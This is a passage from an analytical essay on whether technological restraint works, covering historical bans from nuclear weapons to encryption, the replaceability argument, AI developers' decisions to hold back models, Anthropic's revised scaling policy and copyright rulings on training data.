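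Vermeer counts this as a failure of governance, especially since other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it. The blog post *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* from AI Impacts, a research group, treats the same episode as a sign that restraint can work, because only one researcher is known to have done it and the authorities arrested him. Both are partly right, since the rules did not prevent the first use but did not collapse afterwards. Low demand, medical regulation and the threat of prison have so far delayed the technology's use, with one known breach. The delay may not be permanent. Many leading scientists opposed a further moratorium in 2019, and the World Health Organization later recommended ways of governing the technology instead of a pause.

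### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. AI Impacts puts the actual share at about 20 percent since the late 1980s. No single law caused the shortfall. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) writes that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Costs had fallen with experience until about 1970, then began to rise. With fewer new plants, engineers had less practice and tried fewer designs, which helped keep costs high. Regulators had little reason to loosen the rules, because people would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for cheap electricity.

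Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suggests that opposition effectively banned some types of nuclear technology, even though no legislature did. He infers that public sentiment can change a technology's commercial potential. Regulation probably does not explain all of the American shortfall in nuclear power, because demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the early 1970s than planners had expected.

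Nuclear power spread around the world, but some countries restricted or abandoned it. France built many reactors, while Italy banned them. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its plants. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that the extension would have earned the plants' owners about €73 billion in extra profits. Germany reversed the decision in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and shut its last reactors in 2023.

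Nobody stopped nuclear weapons from being invented. The United States used them in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Between those dates, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws the lesson that rivals are unlikely to find a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

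Governments had more success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built them, and South Africa dismantled its arsenal. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If these include the ten that succeeded, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters stopped short of a bomb.

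Physical limits helped sustain this restraint. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs uranium or plutonium, the plants to process it and usually a test, and outsiders can watch for all of these. Sandberg adds that political pressure mattered more than legal restrictions.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers took up genetically modified crops quickly in the late 1990s. In Europe, campaigners who had been organising since the 1980s turned public opinion against the crops, although nobody had shown that they had harmed anyone. Green parties were in the governing coalitions of France and Germany, and in 1999 European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the chance of this moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. The figure is a guess by an author who has taken part in AI protests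 and spent only a few hours on each historical case.

The difference outlasted the moratorium. Europe grows about 100,000 hectares of genetically modified crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But Europe imports them, so its rules have affected where the crops grow more than whether people use them.

European shoppers lost little, because ordinary maize and soya were easy to buy and the early modified varieties mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. A few governments also controlled approvals for the whole continent. The same seeds were for sale on both sides of the Atlantic, so institutions and public opinion explain the difference much better than the state of the technology does.

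### The public genome project and Celera

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, its leaders agreed to publish new sequences within 24 hours. This kept the laboratories from holding data back while they wrote papers or applied for patents. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched Celera Genomics, a company that promised to finish sooner and planned to sell access to its database.

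The public laboratories responded to Celera by working faster and continuing to publish, rather than trying to stop it. The two sides announced their draft genomes together in June 2000. Celera could use the public data without sharing its own, much as AI companies can take pages from Common Crawl and keep their training sets private. But it had trouble selling data so similar to what the public laboratories gave away, and in 2005 it released its data to the public.

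The human genome was sequenced on time or early, and the data stayed open because funders made quick publication a condition of funding. The economist Heidi Williams estimated that Celera's temporary restrictions on some genes reduced later research and product development on them by 20 to 30 percent.

Competition made both sides hurry, as Dafoe would expect, but it did not push them towards the same data practices. One competitor was a public body that did not need to make a profit. No public laboratory of similar size was competing to train language models in 2020.

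### Strong encryption

Until the 1970s, encryption was almost entirely a government activity. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The US National Security Agency (NSA) worried that foreign governments would use it to hide their communications. According to Vermeer, the agency tried to cut off public funding for the research, then warned that a scientific symposium might break the arms-export rules. After newspapers and Congress objected, the agency negotiated with academics in 1979, and they agreed to a limited security review.

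For about two decades the American government treated encryption products as munitions and refused to let companies export strong ones. But banks, shops and hospitals needed encryption once they went online, and anyone could copy the software. In 1996 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Court cases based on free speech weakened the controls further, and the government removed most of them within a few years.

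Barnett and colleagues say that the restrictions of the 1990s "collapsed within five years". This is fair for that decade's most ambitious plans, such as the Clipper Chip, which would have given the government a way to read encrypted messages. The export controls lasted much longer before they failed, and Vermeer judges that they very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption. But determined users could still get it, and they may have been the ones the NSA worried about most. Companies also built weak "export-grade" encryption into their products to comply with the rules, which did some harm to American security and left flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

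### When bans work

Sandberg reviewed a wider range of attempts to restrict technologies and looked for patterns. In his view, bans can work under three conditions:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
- Nobody wants it, or only a few people do.
- A single point of decision and enforcement exists.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

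A government can sometimes create a single point of control. In 2006 the United States restricted online gambling by forbidding banks and card companies to process the payments. Some Americans still got around the rule, but no large gambling market aimed at them developed. None of the bans Sandberg reviewed was completely effective, but he observes that research and commerce are easier to restrict than the technology itself, because scientists and businesses usually work in the open and want to obey the law. For example, bans on recreational drugs sharply reduced scientific research on them but did not stop criminals from making them.

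The table rates the six cases, three of which are split in two. The ratings are rough judgements made with hindsight, and knowing how a case ended makes it hard to rate the advantage fairly.

| Case | Advantage to the user | Substitutes | Visibility | Who had to hold back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, though a short pause cost little | Few | Low | A small research community | Short delay, then safety rules |
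| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatments | Medium | Many clinics | No known use |
| Heritable gene editing | Large for a few families | Embryo screening, in most cases | Medium | Many clinics | Delay, with one known breach |
| Nuclear power | Medium | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity | Very high | Governments and utilities | Restricted or abandoned in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection, for some states | High | Dozens of states | Invented, but spread slowed |
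| Modified crops in Europe | Medium for farmers | Ordinary crops | High | Many farmers, few approving bodies | Little cultivation, continued imports |
| Modified crops in the US | Medium for farmers | Ordinary crops | High | Nobody, since regulators approved them | Widespread cultivation |
| Proprietary genome data | Large for one company | The public sequence | High | One main company | Open form won |
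| Strong encryption | Large | Only weaker encryption | Very low | Anyone with a computer | Delay, then failure |

Sandberg's conditions fit most of these cases, but he derived them partly from the same history, so the fit is only weak evidence for them. The most useful comparison is between nuclear weapons and encryption. Both offered large advantages, yet governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons far more. Nuclear weapons programs are more visible and need rare materials, which explains the difference better than the size of the advantage does.

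The pause in recombinant DNA research fits the conditions badly. The research was cheap, attractive to ambitious scientists, and hard for outsiders to observe. The pause probably held because it was short and the people involved knew and trusted each other.

### Testing two determinist replies

Nuclear power doesn't meet Barnett and colleagues' criterion of a quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantage, because it has substitutes. Substitutes reduced the losses from restraint, but those losses were still large. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that resistance to nuclear power in some countries has cost $1 billion to $10 billion and caused 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. Substitutes also don't explain why Italy gave up nuclear power while France came to rely on it, since both could import coal and gas. A country with no other source of electricity would probably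 have kept its reactors, but a country with a decent substitute can make the choice on political grounds.

Barnett and colleagues reasonably dismiss human cloning as an example of restraint because its benefits would come too slowly. A cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up, and cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation, so the fact that people have not cloned each other is weak evidence that they could resist a quick gain.

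Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works, are a better test of that. Korzekwa writes that such trials might have made covid vaccines available over a month earlier, which would have prevented thousands of deaths and been worth billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. Yet the medical profession's ethical norms were strong enough that nobody ran one on a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

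A determinist can answer that most of the gain would have gone to the public and little to the companies that had to run the trials. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation. The objection is serious because Dafoe's mechanism also depends on what competitors themselves gain or lose.

Nuclear weapons avoid this problem because the state that builds them gets the advantage. Most states that considered them did without, although Barnett and colleagues cite them as proof that restraint fails. Some could rely on an ally's weapons as a kind of substitute, but diplomats had to create that arrangement. Sweden gave up its programme in the late 1960s without joining a formal alliance, although some of its politicians thought the weapons uniquely important to national security. The criterion is therefore better at predicting that somebody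 will build a decisive technology than how many will. The number matters a lot for AI because a race needs at least two serious competitors.

### Scoring scraping and frontier training separately

Collecting training data and training frontier models are parts of one business, but they differ on most of these conditions.

| | Collecting training data | Training frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| **Infrastructure** | Ordinary servers, or a free download from Common Crawl | 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips in a large data centre |
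| **Demand** | Strong | Very strong |
| **Substitutes** | Openly licensed and paid-for text, with some loss of quality or time | Smaller or specialised models, for some purposes |
| **Actors** | Many crawlers and millions of websites | A few developers, supplied by a few chip factories |
| **Ease of copying** | Very high | Low for the training itself, very high for the finished model |

Scraping resembles encryption in that a ban would be very hard to enforce, because scraping is cheap, operators can disguise their crawlers, and no single authority decides for all websites. But scraping has better substitutes than frontier training does, so by the determinists' criterion it should have been easier to do without, at least around 2020, when models needed far less text. This makes redirection more realistic than prohibition. The closest precedent is the genome project, whose funders left the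 technology alone and changed the terms on which people shared the data. Sandberg's observation about commerce also applies, since a large company that sells a model has customers and assets that a court can reach even if it never identifies the crawler.

Frontier training looks more like the production of nuclear material. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. An authority that wanted to limit training would therefore know where to look, but it would have more trouble telling what the chips were doing. Korzekwa points out that a nuclear plant under construction is recognisable early on, while a data centre that trains an AI may look the same as one that updates a search engine.

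Demand is the main obstacle to restraining AI. Maas found that states and companies were more likely to abandon projects with a long, uncertain path and nothing to sell along the way. AI developers can sell each new model, and they keep much more of the gain than a vaccine company would from a challenge trial. On Dafoe's account, restraint should be weakest under these conditions unless the main rivals accept it together.

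Restrictions on AI may also have to meet a higher standard than restrictions on nuclear weapons. An imperfect restriction on nuclear weapons was still worth having, because ten nuclear powers are much better than twenty-five. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, one breach might be enough. A finished model is also hard to contain, because it can run on a few chips and anyone who obtains its files can copy them. Peter Barnett therefore argues that governments would find it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain it afterwards. An imperfect restriction could still be useful to people who only want to slow development.

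The scores can also change. In 2012 Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in his bedroom, where no inspector would have looked. Training became visible because developers scaled it up, and more efficient methods could make it hard to detect again. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If training time stayed the same, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in less than two at the fastest. AI Impacts expects this progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Nuclear power offers some support for that, since even new reactors mostly use designs from before 1970.

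## Does it matter if one researcher or one company holds back?

Most of the restraint that has succeeded so far came from governments, funders or whole professions. A single engineer or company has far less power, and many of them conclude that refusing would be pointless because somebody else would do the work. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he partly regretted his life's work, but consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

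### Glover's chemist and the bean bandits

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that another applicant would take the job. People who judge acts by their consequences, as Glover does, find this hard to answer. Yet the same argument would defend almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do it.

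Glover mainly replies that the scientist has overlooked some of the consequences. If he turns the job down, he can look for more useful research, which the other applicant might not have wanted to do. His refusal may lower his colleagues' opinion of weapons work, whereas a disappointed applicant would only complain about the shortage of jobs. He can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these side effects will not always justify refusing, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by accepting.

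An act can seem harmless only because its harm is spread across many people. In another of Glover's examples, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals a whole plate, each leaves one villager hungry. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any of them to notice. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) explain that this share equals one villager's lunch.

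Scraping is more like the bean theft than the job in the weapons laboratory, because any number of developers can copy the same website, whereas only one person can fill a vacancy. If one developer declines, no other developer copies the site twice to make up for it. That restraint may spare the site's owner some traffic, but it may not save her income if the remaining developers train models that compete with her work.

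Politicians use a similar excuse for selling weapons to oppressive governments. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls it the inconsequence argument. In 2014 the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, defended the sale of tear gas to Hong Kong partly by saying that its police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen replies that an extra seller can push down prices, so the buyer gets more weapons. He also thinks sellers should act on the evidence they have beforehand, so a seller who had every reason to think the sale would make a difference is not excused because another supplier later turns up.

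By that standard, OpenAI cannot defend GPT-3 just by pointing to the similar models that followed. It needed some reason in 2020 to expect them. Jack Clark, an early employee who later co-founded Anthropic, writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) that at the time of the first GPT models, he and his colleague Dario Amodei felt they were "seeing around a corner others didn't know was there". People who believed this had little reason to think others were about to do the same. But Cottier found some evidence that people at OpenAI worried about another developer getting there first, and Google and Microsoft were already training models larger than GPT-2.

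### How replaceable people are

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do what a person or company declines to do. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours helped to popularise the idea, then apologised for oversimplifying it. Its early advice had sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job is typically close to zero, and had used this to partly defend taking harmful jobs. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) still holds that people usually make less difference than they appear to, but says that nobody knows how much less. Even if half the harm would have happened anyway, a person who takes a very harmful job still adds a great deal of harm.

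Replacement is incomplete for several reasons. An employer may not find anyone else suitable, or may have to settle for someone worse. Whoever takes the job also leaves another job, which a third person may fill, and so on. Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that the true effect of a career choice depends on every step in this chain. These points applied strongly to language models in 2020, when a shortage of engineers who could train very large ones was among the main obstacles for OpenAI's imitators.

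"Somebody else would have done it" also usually answers only the question of whether a thing would have happened. Restraint can affect several other things:

- When it happens, and so how long other people have to prepare.
- Who does it first, and so whose habits and business model spread.
- What form it takes, such as which data a model learns from and who can use it.
- What other people in the field regard as normal.

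### Five developers or twenty

If five developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently abstains with probability 0.9, the probability that all five abstain is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With 20 developers it is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so at least one will probably build the model even though each is very likely to abstain.

| Capable developers | Probability that all abstain | Chance that one developer's refusal is decisive |
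|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

A refusal is decisive if every other developer also abstains, and the last column gives the probability of that. One company's restraint is much more likely to be decisive when there are few developers. For 20 developers to be as likely as five to all hold back, each would have to abstain with probability 0.974. The restraint also has to last. If the five developers make the choice afresh every year, the probability that they all abstain three years running is 0.59³, or about 0.21.

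However, developers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose four of the five copy the leader, who abstains with probability 0.9. Compared with independent decisions, this raises the probability that all five abstain from 0.59 to 0.9, and the probability that all five go ahead from 0.00001 to 0.1. Imitation makes both extremes more likely, and makes the leader's decision far more important than anyone else's.

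Developers may also copy action more readily than restraint. Suppose each of the five would abstain with probability 0.9 if left alone, but builds the model as soon as any rival does. The probability that nobody builds it is still 0.59. In the remaining 41 percent of cases, all five build it, compared with an average of 1.2 developers if they ignored each other. This imbalance seems likely where money is at stake, because a popular product is visible and takes customers, while a decision not to build something often stays secret.

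Glover calls such self-reinforcing effects spirals. Refusals can build on each other much as withdrawals do in a bank run, but he points out that people can rarely predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

### Models that developers held back

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

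Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of the model and planned to publish it. After talking to OpenAI's staff and others, he decided not to, partly because he did not want to undermine a precedent for caution. In August, two researchers from Brown University published a copy of the full-sized model anyway. OpenAI's restraint had kept such a model from the public for about six months. It may have had a more lasting effect on how companies release models. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service that it could monitor, and leading American developers now usually release their best models that way. They also have a commercial reason to do so, because customers must keep paying for access.

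Developers have sometimes delayed even announcing a model. Cottier roughly estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper seven months after it finished training the model, and could have published it four months sooner. DeepMind could have published its paper on Gopher nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to understand or reduce the possible harms before many others had such models.

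Cottier thinks that both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models. This is more convincing for GPT-3, because GPT-3 persuaded others to scale. Its four-month delay is substantial compared with the roughly six months he thinks a rival would have needed to match it unprompted. By the time DeepMind described Gopher, its rivals had known about GPT-3 for a year and a half. A company also loses fairly little from delays like these, and much less than it would by stopping its research, because it can keep using results it hasn't published.

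A company gives up more by withholding a product. Google did not fully open Meena or its successor LaMDA, announced in May 2021, to the public. Its managers worried that a chatbot that made things up would damage the company's reputation, and Google had a very profitable search engine to protect. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the end of March 2023, Google and Anthropic had both released chatbots.

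Their restraint probably delayed mass-market chatbots but did not prevent them. Google could likely have launched one at least a year before ChatGPT, and its caution let a much smaller company take the lead. Both companies held back while no rival had a hugely popular chatbot and stopped holding back within four months of one appearing, much as Dafoe's account of competition would predict.

### A resignation over training data

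Ed Newton-Rex led the audio team at Stability AI and got Stable Audio built on licensed music, while the company trained its image generator on pictures from the web. He could not change the company's view that developers could lawfully train on copyrighted work without permission, and he resigned over it in November 2023.

Stability did not adopt his view after he left, so his resignation had little direct effect on its models, but it freed him to campaign. In January 2024 he launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies generative AI models whose developers had permission to use their training data. It began with nine certified companies, mostly in music. He later organised a public statement against unlicensed training, which tens of thousands of artists and writers signed.

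His case fits Glover's argument about side effects well. Stability could replace him as head of audio, but his replacement would not have set up Fairly Trained. Its certificates let customers choose models trained on licensed data, and help to refute the claim that nobody can build a product with rights holders' permission. But the leading language-model developers have not followed this example.

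### Three decisions in 2026

When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still very capable of hacking. Moonshot also published the model's weights, its trained parameters, in November, so others can train it on the missing material. But holding back did not ruin Moonshot's competitive position. By early December the model led its open-weight rivals on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

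Anthropic had made a much more ambitious promise in September 2023, to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. In it, Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

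The original promise was weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, points out that a footnote allowed exceptions. At first these covered only extreme emergencies. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could mean a costly pause.

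Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments or rivals to act. A report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

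Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model like its own, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay as needed to match them. This second promise resembles the version of the two-company game in which each company prefers to hold back if the other does. It has the same weakness, because if every developer waited for all the others to adopt strong safeguards, none would have to adopt them.

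Anthropic (2026) writes that within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks broadly similar to its original policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so since 2023. Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit, because the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Williams and Freund now worry that these companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

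The retreat also damaged trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any developer's safety promises as worthless. By 26 May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the dropped promise as one reason. The statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026). Such criticism makes breaking a promise more damaging to a company, but it may also discourage other companies from making one.

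Competitors find it easier to withhold knowledge they had not planned to sell. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that they also restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

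Because two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third may well find them too. Secrecy is still useful if it lasts long enough for people to change their encryption. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that both companies will switch their own systems by mid-2027. Their silence gives banks and governments time to do the same. Nobody outside the companies can judge how much time banks and governments have, partly because the companies are keeping secret when they found the weaknesses.

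### Staying at the frontier to influence it

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, they could have left the field, but they started a rival company. The usual argument for doing so is that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better if some of the leading developers are cautious. Cautious developers can study the dangers of the strongest models, invent safeguards that others copy, and give governments well-informed advice. To do this they have to keep up, which means training ever larger models. Anthropic makes this argument when it warns that responsible developers who paused would lose their "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

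There is some evidence for this influence. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. It says that some other companies have since built similar filters. Glover's scientist would struggle to have a comparable influence, because the most he could do inside the laboratory was work slowly without getting fired. Glover warned that such deception may spread into the rest of a person's life. Anthropic's founders avoided that problem by running their own company, but they then had to win customers.

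The main objection is that Anthropic's founders joined the race they were worried about. Glover's scientist at least keeps another applicant out of the job, whereas OpenAI and Google carried on after Anthropic joined, with one more competitor to fear. In the example of five developers, adding a sixth that also abstains with probability 0.9 lowers the chance that all abstain from 0.59 to 0.53. The newcomer could make up for this by persuading each of the others to abstain with probability 0.92 instead of 0.9, a small enough change that the argument for joining is not absurd. But if the newcomer is certain to go ahead, persuading the others cannot prevent the model from being built. At best, the newcomer can improve how and when that happens.

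The argument is also partly circular. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Each company's progress is part of the other's reason to continue. Both may be right that they can't slow down alone, but that is a better argument for slowing down together, as several company heads proposed in 2026, than for continuing at full speed.

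Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company stays at the frontier to make AI safer or to win, since it would train much the same models either way. Its motive should be easier to see when it has a clear lead and could wait without falling behind. Anthropic gave up a possible early lead in 2022 by not releasing Claude, which counts in its favour. Keeping its remaining promise to delay when it is clearly ahead would be a harder test, because there is now far more money to lose.

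## How far law has changed the way developers obtain data

Companies that won't give up an advantage voluntarily may still do so if a court makes keeping it expensive enough. Copyright law is the main test of this for training data, because developers must copy works to train on them, and copying normally requires the owner's permission. Every country makes exceptions, but the exceptions differ widely.

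### Four starting rules

| Place | Rule | Can owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Fair use, which judges apply case by case | Only by suing and winning |
| **European Union** | Anyone with lawful access may copy works for text and data mining (2019) | Yes, except when research bodies do the mining |
| **Japan** | Anyone may copy works for purposes other than enjoying them (Article 30-4, in force since 2019) | No, but the exception ends where copying would unreasonably harm the owner |
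| **China** | Public AI services must use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property (2023) | In principle |

American law has no rule written for AI training. Judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A developer has a stronger case if the purpose is transformative, meaning that the copy serves a new end and does not just replace the original. In 2020, nobody knew how a court would apply these factors to GPT-3.

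European law allows text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material by computer, unless the owner opts out by expressly reserving the right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Japan's exception has no opt-out, but government guidance from 2024 excludes some copying, such as copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. Under Chinese technical guidance from the same year, developers should not collect pages that robots.txt disallows, and should reject any source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political material.

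There is little sign that models from the four places were trained on noticeably different text, which suggests that these rules did not determine what developers collected. OpenAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the Japanese researchers behind the Swallow models all drew heavily on Common Crawl. In a 2024 paper on a model that handles both images and text, DeepSeek named Anna's Archive, a pirate library, as a source of over a million books, although Chinese rules required lawful sources for public services. Meta was taking books from pirate libraries at about the same time.

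The comparison relies on developers describing their data, and many do not. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases on 24 points about pretraining. Mistral 7B, from France, scored 1, while Meta's first Llama model scored 10. Only two releases met the standard for reporting the languages of the text.

Developers can also choose where to train. Copyright applies country by country, so a company can copy works where the law is lenient and sell the model elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain.

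Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this applies to any model on the European market, wherever its developer trained it. Lawyers disagree about whether European copyright rules can apply to training done elsewhere, but the Act has had some effect on American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a code of practice that commits them to follow robots.txt, while Meta refused to sign.

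### Two rulings in California

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on training within days of each other. Both cases involved books from pirate libraries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup treated three of the company's practices separately:

- Anthropic trained models on books. Alsup held that this was fair use, because the models learned from the books to write new text, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work.
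- It bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup found this fair too, since each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic had paid for.
- It downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library. This, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) emphasises, was not fair use.

JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) describes the result as a line between legally purchased and illegal books. That line depends on how a developer gets its copy, not on what the author wants. A novelist whose book Anthropic bought second-hand has not agreed to its use and receives no payment.

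Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he was much less sympathetic to training. He thought a model could flood the market with competing books, making it harder for authors to sell theirs, an argument known as market dilution. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had offered hardly any evidence of this. In many other cases, he wrote, training without permission would be illegal. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) calls the two rulings opposite, which is an exaggeration because both judges ruled for the developer but gave different reasons. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each decision was confined to the evidence in its own case.

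Meta had warned that a ruling against it would hold back the technology. Chhabria found this ridiculous, because companies that expected to earn billions from their models could find a way to pay for books if they needed them so badly. Meta's own staff had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before the company turned to a pirate library.

### The price of seven million pirated books

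Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and a different judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* puts the payment at about $3,000 for each eligible book, four times the legal minimum for ordinary infringement. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Authors gave up only their claims over its past copying, so they can still sue over its future conduct or anything Claude writes.

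Accounts differ on whether Anthropic used the files in its products. *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, says the company trained Claude on pirated copies. But Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the two pirate collections. If so, Anthropic made the largest copyright payment in American history for obtaining and keeping books, and did not have to change any model on sale as a result.

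Anthropic could afford the settlement, though it was large. It raised $13 billion from investors in the week it announced the settlement, and Silicon Canals reports that it is paying in four instalments. The price per book was also lower than the $5,000 HarperCollins had offered for a licence, although a licence would have let Anthropic keep using the book.

The settlement ended the case without setting a precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Other courts need not follow Alsup's view of training either. Several people have appealed against the settlement's approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

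### The ROSS decision

In September 2026, an American appeals court ruled for the first time on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, which three computer science students had founded to build a legal search engine.

ROSS first asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). ROSS then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 practice questions with answers taken from court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but the contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write for each point of law.

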